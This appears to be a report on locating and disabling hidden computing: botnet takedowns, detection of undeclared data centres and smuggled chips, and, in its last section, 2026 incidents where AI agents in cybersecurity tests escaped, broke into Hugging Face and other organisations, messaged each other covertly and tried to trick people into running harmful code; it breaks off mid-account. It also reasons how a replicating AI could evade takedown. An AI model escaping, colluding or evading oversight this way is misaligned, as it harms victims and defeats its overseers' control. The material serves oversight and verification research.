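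Members of the Conficker Working Group said their biggest failure was not getting the infected computers cleaned. A year after the worm appeared, it was still on between 5 and 13 million computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used nearly six years of sinkhole records to track infections in 62 countries. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the Working Group began blocking the domain names the worm used to get instructions. The worm could keep spreading without new instructions from its author.

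After the peak, the number of infected machines in the median country fell by 37% a year, which halves it about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected after six years. At the median rate, a million infections would take about ten years to fall to 10,000 and about 30 years to fall to one.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national programmes to warn the owners of infected computers and help clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up Conficker any faster. If the programmes had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one they measured would still turn up about 54% of the time. The study had too few programmes to compare to reliably detect a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it was no longer doing anything.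 That would have been a poor reason, since about 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, which was newer and more dangerous, also appeared in records of Conficker infections.

Even counting the infected machines was difficult. The sinkholes recorded 223 million different internet addresses in 2009, many times the number of infected computers. A German home connection typically received a new address every day, so one computer could appear under hundreds of addresses in a year, while a Dutch one might keep its address for months. Elsewhere, many computers shared one address and appeared as a single machine. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses seen each hour. Each count captured only a fraction of the botnet, because many computers were off, but the counts showed fairly well how fast the botnet was shrinking.

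Conficker was still circulating years later. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports that the security company Trend Micro counted over 2.5 million infections in 2017. That is a total for the whole year, so it doesn't mean the worm had grown since 2014.

### Emotet and PlugX: using the criminals' own controls

On 27 January 2021, Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* announced that investigators had taken control of Emotet, one of the most significant botnets of the previous decade. Authorities in eight countries took part. According to The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’*, they took the network down from the inside and redirected victims' machines to police-controlled servers.

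Emotet returned within the year after its operators, who had lost their machines, infected more. Conficker's author, by contrast, had abandoned millions of machines that stayed infected. A count of infected computers in the spring of 2021 would have made the Emotet takedown look much more successful than the Conficker one, but could not have shown whether anyone still had the program and was willing to use it.

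In a few cases the authorities have removed the malware themselves. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used a program called PlugX to control and steal from thousands of Windows computers. In September 2023, as Courthouse News reports, the French security company Sekoia discovered the server that sent the hackers' commands. French police controlled it by July 2024. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which whoever controlled the server could send.

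The FBI first tested the command to make sure it removed the PlugX malware, left the computer's ordinary functions alone and collected none of the owner's data. In August 2024 it obtained the first of nine warrants to use the command on computers in the United States. By the time the last warrant expired, on 3 January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. It then notified the owners through their internet providers.

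Of the hunts so far, this one came closest to confirming that its targets were disabled, but 4,258 is only a count of successes and doesn't show what share of the infected machines were reached. A computer that stayed off throughout those months would not have received the command. The warrants also covered only computers in the United States, and nothing prevented the hackers from infecting the same machines again.

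The FBI used the same approach on a larger botnet, Qakbot, in August 2023. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026) says the FBI also obtained the criminals' database, which listed more than 700,000 infections in 230 countries over four years. Investigators who capture such records don't have to search for the victims.

Conficker's defenders controlled the domain names that infected machines contacted for instructions, so they could see millions of machines connecting. But they could not command those machines to delete the worm, because its author had used encryption to prevent anyone who merely registered a domain name from taking over the botnet.

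The PlugX operation was also slow. Eleven months passed between the discovery of the server and the first American warrant. Most of the computers were still infected by then, because PlugX did not react to the investigation.

### Operation Endgame and the speed of recovery

Since May 2024, police forces in Europe and North America have carried out repeated takedowns in Operation Endgame. The takedowns mainly target malware that gives ransomware gangs initial access to a network. Its developers rent it out as a service, so one takedown can affect many criminal groups. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* gives the results of most rounds. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) describes the latest round, which Europol announced on 12 November 2026.

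| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | New variants and successors of groups hit in 2024 | About 300 | 650 | Operation Endgame |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | – | Operation Endgame |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | Operation Endgame |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 | Otto |

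Police also cleaned 14,971 infected websites in June 2026 and another 681 in November. These were legitimate sites, such as those of restaurants and car repair shops, that criminals had altered to infect visitors.

The May 2025 round was partly a response to groups that had re-emerged after the first round. DanaBot, one of its targets, reappeared about six months later with a new version and new servers, according to Daily Security Review's *DanaBot Resurfaces with New Windows Variant Six Months After Takedown*.

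Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing service, recovered faster. In May 2025 police and companies seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that Lumma's infrastructure was growing again within weeks and that attacks on Trend Micro's customers had returned to their usual level by July. Lumma's developer claimed on a criminal forum that its main server was in a country the police could not reach, and that the police had instead broken in remotely and twice erased all its disks, including the backups. The developer said the team had since restored access. Lumma then moved much of its business to other hosting companies, some of them in Russia.

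Later in 2025 somebody published the names of Lumma's alleged leaders. Trend Micro then saw a marked decline in Lumma's activity, and many of its customers switched to rivals such as StealC. Lumma's activity began rising again in the week of 20 October. Operation Endgame targeted StealC in June 2026, and in November investigators took down another 102 of its servers. Either StealC's operators had rebuilt in five months or the first operation had missed those servers.

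Some targets have stayed down longer. Rhadamanthys, another password stealer, dropped out of the top 20 malware families by number of command servers in Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026), which covers the first half of the year. It may still have had some servers, since the family in twentieth place had 65. VenomRAT was a target in the same round, and Greek police had arrested its main suspect. Spamhaus still found 113 VenomRAT servers, down 39% from the previous half-year. The total number of botnet command servers fell by 30%, from 21,425 to 14,952, so VenomRAT's decline was only slightly larger than the overall one.

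The police may not deserve all the credit for the overall fall. The total had risen by 24% in the half-year after the May 2025 round, and the latest figure is close to the level of early 2024, when Operation Endgame began. Part of the decline also reflects criminals switching tools. Servers running Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals misuse, fell by 2,341, while those running a free alternative, Sliver, rose by 1,104. Spamhaus doesn't know whether takedowns, changing preferences or both caused the shift.

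Repeated takedowns may still be worthwhile. A criminal group that spends two months rebuilding steals less in that time, and the seized databases let millions of people change stolen passwords. As with the Scud patrols, though, the benefit depends on continuing the takedowns.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

A takedown begins only after somebody has noticed the malware. Mandiant reports that intruders go undetected for a median of 14 days worldwide, but that figure combines intruders with very different aims. Many criminals want a fast payment, and a gang that locks a company's files has to reveal itself to collect the ransom. Spies try to remain unnoticed for as long as the information is useful.

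Mandiant attributes the recent rise in the median largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Endigest, a website that publishes AI-written summaries, gives an average of 122 days for these cases. In some of the longest cases, intruders using a program called BRICKSTORM went undetected for nearly 400 days, according to Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026). They put it on unmonitored network devices and kept it in memory, where it left few traces. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so an investigator who arrived on day 400 would have no record of the first 310.

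A median doesn't show how long the slower half of the cases lasted. Suppose that in a typical year 80 intrusions last 10 days each and 20 last 400 days each. The median is 10 days, but the average is 88. The long intrusions account for 8,000 of the 8,800 total days of intrusion, so on any given day they make up about 91% of the intrusions under way, although they are only a fifth of the year's cases.

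The true median is probably worse, because the reported one includes only intrusions that somebody has found. Mandiant's figures also come from its own investigations, and a company that never suspects a break-in has no reason to hire an investigator.

The difference would matter more for software that copies itself. At the replication rate used earlier, one AI system would become about four in 14 days and about 200,000 in 122 days. If each copy needed four accelerators, 200,000 copies would need 800,000, so a shortage of hardware would almost certainly have slowed replication long before then. Even so, an early estimate of how many copies to look for could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

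### What an AI system would share with a botnet

Takedowns have worked best when one point controlled many machines, the machines had to keep contacting it, and the companies or governments in charge of the infrastructure helped. An AI agent that calls a model on a provider's servers would have all of these weaknesses. It would depend on the provider even more than a botnet depends on its controller, because the agent stops when the provider closes its account, whereas the Conficker worm kept spreading without its author.

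An agent running on its own copy of the weights might have no such centre. This is an inference from how the software works, and the takedowns described here involved only ordinary malware. A hijacked computer is of little use to a criminal who cannot send it orders, but an AI agent could choose its next steps without outside instructions. It would still use the network to earn money, find new machines or affect anything outside its own, but it could do so through thousands of ordinary websites. Defenders would then have no single domain name to redirect to a sinkhole, so they could not get a list of infected machines that way. If the copies did coordinate, they might do so directly with one another, as Conficker's later version could.

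The defenders probably could not rely on a built-in delete command like the one in PlugX either. They would need access to each machine, through its owner, the hosting company or a flaw in its security.

Cooperation from hosts would matter as much as it does now. Nearly half of the command servers that Spamhaus counted in early 2026 were in the United States, the Netherlands and Germany, whose police all take part in Operation Endgame. But Stark Industries, which hosted the second-largest number of newly observed servers, is described by Spamhaus as a "bulletproof" host, meaning one that tolerates criminal customers. An AI system with its own weights could look for a similar host, although it would need one with suitable accelerators.

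Running copies of a large model would probably be easier to remove than Conficker was, because they need more hardware. Conficker could live on almost any old Windows computer, and it used so little of the machine's capacity that owners had no reason to investigate. A large model would fill the memory of several expensive chips, and their owner would probably notice that they were busy. Weights that were stored on a disk but not running might last as long as Conficker did.

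An AI system might also change its methods faster than a human malware author. Conficker's second version appeared 38 days after the first. The Working Group had almost three weeks to prepare before a later version increased the list of domain names to 50,000 a day, because that version's code set a starting date of 1 April. An AI system that changed how its copies communicated would not have to give that much notice.

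## Undeclared data centres, hidden bitcoin mines and smuggled chips

A botnet runs on other people's computers, and some of the owners eventually notice. A government or company that hides its own AI chips avoids this risk, since everyone with access to the building may be helping to conceal them. Searchers have to find the hardware itself, regardless of what it is running.

No treaty yet requires anyone to declare AI chips, so nobody has carried out this search in earnest. The best evidence comes from researchers who map data centres using public sources, and from Chinese bitcoin miners and chip smugglers, who have reasons to hide similar machines.

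### How much power a cluster draws

Nvidia's H100 accelerator is the usual unit for measuring AI computing. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates a total of about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip, once each chip's share of a server's processors, fans and power supplies is included. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) also includes the network switches and estimates about 150 MW.

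The table uses 1.3 kW per chip. Most of the comparisons come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines the size at which each detection method stops working.

| H100s | Power | Usual cooling | What else looks or draws power like it | Known data centres of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Rows of large chillers or cooling towers | Aluminium smelters, large bitcoin mines | Epoch AI's 99 mapped sites average about 160 MW |
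| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Factories, paper mills, university campuses | 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores | Between about 1,300 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 130 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses | 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW |

The power needed for a given amount of computing depends on the chips. Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest site mapped by Epoch AI, a research institute. It has the computing capacity of 1,475,000 H100s and uses 1,246 MW, or about 0.84 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips has the capacity of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. For the same amount of computing, a country hiding Chinese chips would therefore need about two and a half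 times as much power and cooling as one hiding the newest American chips.

A violator that is willing to wait longer needs fewer chips. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a fifth of its theoretical peak, a run of that size would take 100 days on about 29,000 chips drawing 38 MW. Over 18 months, 5,300 chips drawing 7 MW would be enough. The slower run is harder to detect, but searchers have five times as long to find it.

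### Satellite pictures

Satellite images cannot show chips under a roof, so analysts look for equipment outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

Cooling also shows roughly how large the site is. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5 m fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Their other estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of a reference figure. Misidentifying the equipment can make an estimate useless. At a Microsoft site, the analysts mistook condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 GW.

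Cooling equipment stands out most on a small building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s fit in about 2,000 m². Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The chillers for 1,000 H100s look like those on a supermarket, and a installation of 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

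In one test, an automatic classifier for satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten rely largely on this test for their estimate that detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100s. Four misses are too few to set a precise limit, and none of the owners was trying to hide a data centre. Some large data centres are also hard to recognise. Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own chips.

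Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is easier than knowing where to look for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown sites. They are also good for checking owners' claims. In April 2025 the builder of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations.

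Infrared cameras can also help show whether a building is operating. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building that had all its cooling equipment installed and a reported start date of October 2025, but thermal images indicated that it was not operating. The HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources 3.5 m across, which is fine enough to pick out individual pieces of equipment. However, heat alone is not enough to distinguish a small cluster from other businesses that produce heat, such as a bakery.

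Building underground removes most of these signatures, though the digging is visible. Defense One (2021) reported that analysts followed the construction of an Iranian centrifuge hall inside a mountain by tracking the workers on the surface. They knew where to look because the hall was next to an existing nuclear site.

### How much of the world's AI compute outsiders have found

Epoch AI maps data centres from satellite images, permits, news and company statements. In November 2025 its map covered 13 large American sites, which accounted for about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). The mapped share reached 26% by the end of March 2026 (*Largest data center compute*) and 44%, across 86 sites, by September (*AI data centers*). On 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

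That range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much compute exists or how much each site holds. The other half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI started with the United States, looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Its coverage tripled in a year, largely because a small team kept looking.

The same figures could make a search for secret sites seem easier than it would be. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from an announcement, a news report or a permit, and then checks satellite images. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes developers that operate through obscure holding companies for as long as possible, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. Even these developers have to apply to local authorities for building permits. A government hiding a data centre from foreign inspectors could approve the construction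 itself and publish nothing.

### Power and sales records

An electricity company can see that a customer draws 13 MW day and night, but bitcoin mines, smelters and chip factories have similar demand. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A customer with a steady demand of 1.3 MW could be any large cold store.

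The owner can also stay out of the grid's records by generating power on site, though aerial photographs can reveal the generators. Cleanview lists 59 American data centre projects with plans for on-site generation. In the spring of 2025, local opponents of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis photographed 35 gas turbines there from a chartered aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the company had been offered permits for 15.

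*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, identifies transmission lines as a way to find very large sites. The lines are visible even in free satellite images. A builder could bury them, but the trench would take a long time to dig and would itself be visible.

Investigators can also use sales records to estimate how many chips manufacturers have sold, subtract those with known owners and look for the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million to particular companies, 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

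A million H100s would draw 1.3 GW, more than Colossus 2 does, so nobody could plausibly hide them all in one place, but someone could spread them across 1,000 sites of 1,000 chips each. The calculation also depends on the total, and an error of only 5% there would change the number of missing chips by a million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that the sales figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates.

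Tracking future chips is much easier than tracking existing ones. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. If regulators tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to find chips hidden before the rules began.

### Inspectors and informants

Inspectors are best at checking sites they know about. They can count chips, install cameras and return to see whether anything has moved. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that countries could verify compliance with rules at declared data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

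Nuclear inspections give some reason for optimism. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures, while weaker earlier systems missed serious violations. But the strongest systems faced at most a few known attempts at cheating, and an attempt that was never detected would not appear in the record. AI chips also lack the radioactivity that helps inspectors find nuclear material.

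Inspectors need a reason to visit an undeclared site, and an informant may give them one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 200 people work on a hidden cluster and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A small site is therefore harder to detect through informants as well as by satellite, and a state can reduce the chance of a report further by threatening the staff's families.

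### Data centres under the sea

Seawater would hide a data centre from cameras and carry away its heat. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. A Chinese company, Highlander, runs commercial underwater data centres off Hainan. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model in underwater data centres, using the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips.

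The cluster would need 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. To see whether a satellite could detect the warmth, Teague and colleagues divide the heat by the amount of water that carries it away:

Temperature rise = P / (c × v × w × d)

P is the power, c the heat that a cubic metre of water absorbs per degree (about 4 million joules), v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster and d the depth over which the water mixes. With 200 MW, a current of 0.17 m/s, a width of 100 m and a mixing depth of 10 m, the surface warms by 0.3°C. The sea's temperature naturally varies by at least that much, and most coastal currents are faster, which would reduce the warming. In a calm lake the rise could be between 0.7°C and 2.4°C, so a cluster would be harder to hide in sheltered water.

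Transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 Hz. A floating microphone could pick up the hum from 5 to 20 km away, so it would generally have to be inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the searcher would probably have to send an underwater drone to identify the source.

Searchers have a better chance of finding an underwater data centre while its owner is building it. The hull requires skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build. Satellites can follow the ships that lay undersea cables. There are about 60 of these ships worldwide, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables.

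An underwater data centre would also be hard to repair. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Somebody often has to unplug a part by hand, so the owner would need a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship. Teague and colleagues conclude that a disguised factory or a mine would be more likely. Deliveries and workers attract no attention there, although the site might be easier to find once it is running.

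### China's bitcoin miners after the ban

Bitcoin miners use specialised computers to compete in solving a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. These computers draw steady power and need constant cooling, much like AI chips. In May and June 2021 Chinese authorities began ordering miners to shut down, and that September they banned mining nationwide.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin-mining computing power fell from about 75% in September 2019 to 44% in May 2021. The recorded share was zero in July and August 2021, then 22% in September. In January 2022, the last month of the series, it was 21%, and China was still the second-largest mining country, after the United States.

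The fall and the recovery were both partly due to how mining was measured. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing and share the rewards. The Cambridge researchers estimated where miners were from the internet addresses of machines that connected to a few pools, which accounted for only about a third of the world's mining. A miner can also connect through a server in another country and so appear to be there. The same data showed large shares for Ireland and Germany, where nobody knew of mines big enough to explain them.

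The researchers thought it unlikely that Chinese miners had all stopped and then rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. They believed many had continued in secret, routing their traffic abroad at first and taking less trouble to hide as the danger seemed to pass.

But most of the shutdown was real. The rate at which Bitcoin miners solve puzzles shows how much computing the whole network is doing, and false addresses cannot alter that rate. The network's total computing fell by 38% in June 2021, close to China's share just before the crackdown. It would hardly have changed if most Chinese miners had merely disguised their addresses. AI has no equivalent public total, so a searcher would have to estimate the world's AI activity from chip sales and power use.

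In November 2025 Reuters reported that mining in China was growing again, helped by cheap surplus electricity in regions such as Xinjiang. It cited estimates of China's share of world mining from Hashrate Index, an industry data service (14%), and the analytics company CryptoQuant (15% to 20%). These estimates use different methods from the Cambridge series, so they do not show that the share fell after 2022. But they suggest that a large illegal industry survived for more than four years in a country with extensive surveillance and state-owned power companies.

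Bitcoin mining worldwide drew more than 10 GW in early 2022, so the hidden fifth drew at least 2 GW, as much power as 1.5 million H100s use. Miners spread their machines across many small sites, some of which got their own power from small dams.

It is unclear how hard the authorities looked. Local officials with surplus electricity to sell had reasons to tolerate mines, and a bitcoin mine does not threaten anyone's security. The series is therefore better evidence of how much can survive a loosely enforced ban than of how much could survive a determined search. Bitcoin machines are also easier to scatter than AI chips used for training, since each works alone and exchanges hardly any data.

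### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would draw about 180 MW. The Financial Times later reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months of 2025.

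Prosecutors have accounted for far fewer chips. In December 2025 the U.S. Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and a later model, the H200. Workers in a related part of the scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "Sandkyan". At roughly $30,000 a chip, the case involved about 5,000 chips, or 4% of the middle estimate for 2024. Other cases would raise the share, but prosecutions don't include smuggling that went undetected.

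Investigators uncovered these schemes with the help of tips, paperwork and trackers. In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud after an anonymous tip led police to investigate servers that were later sent to Malaysia. That August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments. A tracker is far more precise than a satellite search, but officials have to suspect a shipment before it leaves.

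Inspecting the declared destination does not always work either. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. They alleged that the group had set up dummy servers which, like the Iraqi decoys, were meant to satisfy auditors who counted objects without testing them. An auditor who switched on a few and checked their serial numbers would have been much more likely to notice.

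Smuggled chips are also easier to hide than chips banned everywhere, because buyers in China have to conceal them from American officials, who cannot enter Chinese data centres, but not necessarily from their own government. Finding an H200 in China is also weaker evidence of smuggling than it was, because President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales to approved customers there.

### Chips that report their location

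Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on detecting secret data centres. They argue that these may be hard to find and that several may be able to train a model together, whereas the chips come from a few suppliers that regulators can monitor. One method of locating a chip uses trusted servers in known places. The servers send the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the servers time the reply.

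Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Slow equipment can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but nothing can make it seem closer. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not answer a Singapore server in less than 26 milliseconds.

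The secret key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can put it in another device in Singapore and have that device answer instead. The owner can also disconnect the chip. A missing reply doesn't show where the chip has gone, but it lets inspectors know which owner to visit. Older chips without a protected key would need a second processor beside them or regular physical checks.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on export-controlled chips, and would have made sellers report suspected diversion. It had not become law by that December, when Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers will not install optional software, though it is useful to honest owners worried about theft.

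China objects to chips that report their location. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained tracking or remote shutdown features, and Nvidia denied that they did. A treaty that relied on location reports would need chips whose design both China and the United States could inspect.

### Rented compute

A developer can also rent chips from a cloud company instead of owning them. The customer's purpose may then be hidden even though the data centre is visible. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless providers have to verify who their customers are.

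Providers already know what hardware each customer orders, how long the job runs, how much energy it uses and what traffic passes between machines, according to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026). Some also record how busy each chip is. Providers do not normally read the customer's code or data.

If large training jobs have to be reported, a customer might split one into smaller jobs to avoid reporting it, as money launderers split bank deposits. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring. Their method compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training. Software then adds up the customer's suspicious jobs, including those that follow one another and those that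 run together and exchange data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, somebody investigates.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the first check flags anything above 10²⁴. If a customer runs 50 jobs of 2 × 10²⁴ operations, each job is below the threshold, but the first check flags all of them and their sum reaches it. Disguising the jobs does not help much, because a customer can add false activity but cannot remove the computing that training needs.

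Seferis and Fist support this by reasoning through cases and did not test the method on real customers. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host such a job, and that they check identities and share reports, which they do only in part. A customer with 50 front companies could avoid having its usage added together unless investigators linked the companies. The method is meant to detect training, so copies of a finished model answering requests could stay below every limit, since one copy may need only a few chips.

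When an AI system runs on rented servers, investigators can ask the company that owns them about it. Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Weijers, Veld and Baker found that American companies operate 48% of the data centre projects outside the United States in their dataset, weighted by investment. The US government could therefore reach many servers abroad by asking American companies, without needing a treaty.

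### One large site or many small ones

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says large-scale compute is detectable because of its physical size. *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise argues that governments would need to watch some enormous data centres and a few chip makers, provided they acted soon.

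A single site of 100,000 H100s would probably be hard to hide. It would cost about $5 billion, at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. It would also need enough power for a city, hundreds of workers and a shipment of chips large enough to leave a gap in the sales records. A state might conceal one of these signs, but could hardly conceal all of them for years. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious and say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner tries to hide them.

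The owner could instead divide the cluster among 100 buildings with 1,000 chips each, but communication between the buildings would be an obstacle. In ordinary training, the chips share their results after every step, which takes extremely fast links. Experiments that Seferis and Fist cite cut this traffic about 500-fold by sharing less often, but they used only four servers of eight H100s each and models of up to a billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents, though that is still far smaller than the best models.

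Seferis and Fist expect the remaining traffic between sites to reveal such a project. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A site sending a full copy every hour would need about 4.4 gigabits a second, a steady and unusual flow. Sending one copy a day would need only 185 megabits a second, which many offices use. Nobody has shown that a frontier model can be trained with sites sharing copies so rarely. If it can, monitoring network traffic will be a poor way to find these projects.

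The draft treaty would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen draw about 21 kW, and no satellite or power company could distinguish them from a restaurant kitchen. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take five years to complete 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a training run. To find clusters of fewer than a few thousand chips, searchers have to rely on sales records, informants and data transmitted by the chips.

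Controls on new chips would stop a hidden stock from growing, but not from becoming more useful. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. After three years at that pace, 1,000 hidden chips could do what 27,000 could have done at the start, and would still draw 1.3 MW.

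## AI agents that left their tests in 2026

Searches for hidden chips are still mostly hypothetical, but in 2026 several organisations had to investigate what their own AI agents had done on other people's computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed the main cases in July and August. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a practice system. To measure the models' full abilities, the testers had switched off filters that normally block help with attacks.

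At OpenAI, agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At Anthropic, a faulty set-up connected test agents to the internet, and they broke into the systems of three organisations. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not escape, but some tried to trick real people into running harmful code.

The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*.

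| Case | Began | Noticed | By whom | Evidence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between OpenAI's agents | 12 May | About 26 May, then 27 June | An internal team, then security responders | An agent's activity, then an alert about network scanning | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after an outage |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | Its own AI-based defences | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
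| The same break-in, traced to OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face | Matching stolen credentials | OpenAI ended the tests and locked away the weights |
| Break-ins at three organisations | April | 23–24 July | Anthropic | Review of 141,006 test runs | Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security team | Unusual outgoing traffic | AISI ended every run within an hour |

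### Messages between agents at OpenAI

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a request in a shared store of software packages, where agents working on other tasks could see it. Other agents added notes, and the store became a message board, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately.

Two months passed between the agents' first message and the Hugging Face break-in. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* reported that the agents had communicated undetected for months, citing Bloomberg's account of a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, but according to the technical report that OpenAI published later, staff did notice some of the activity. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an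 alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

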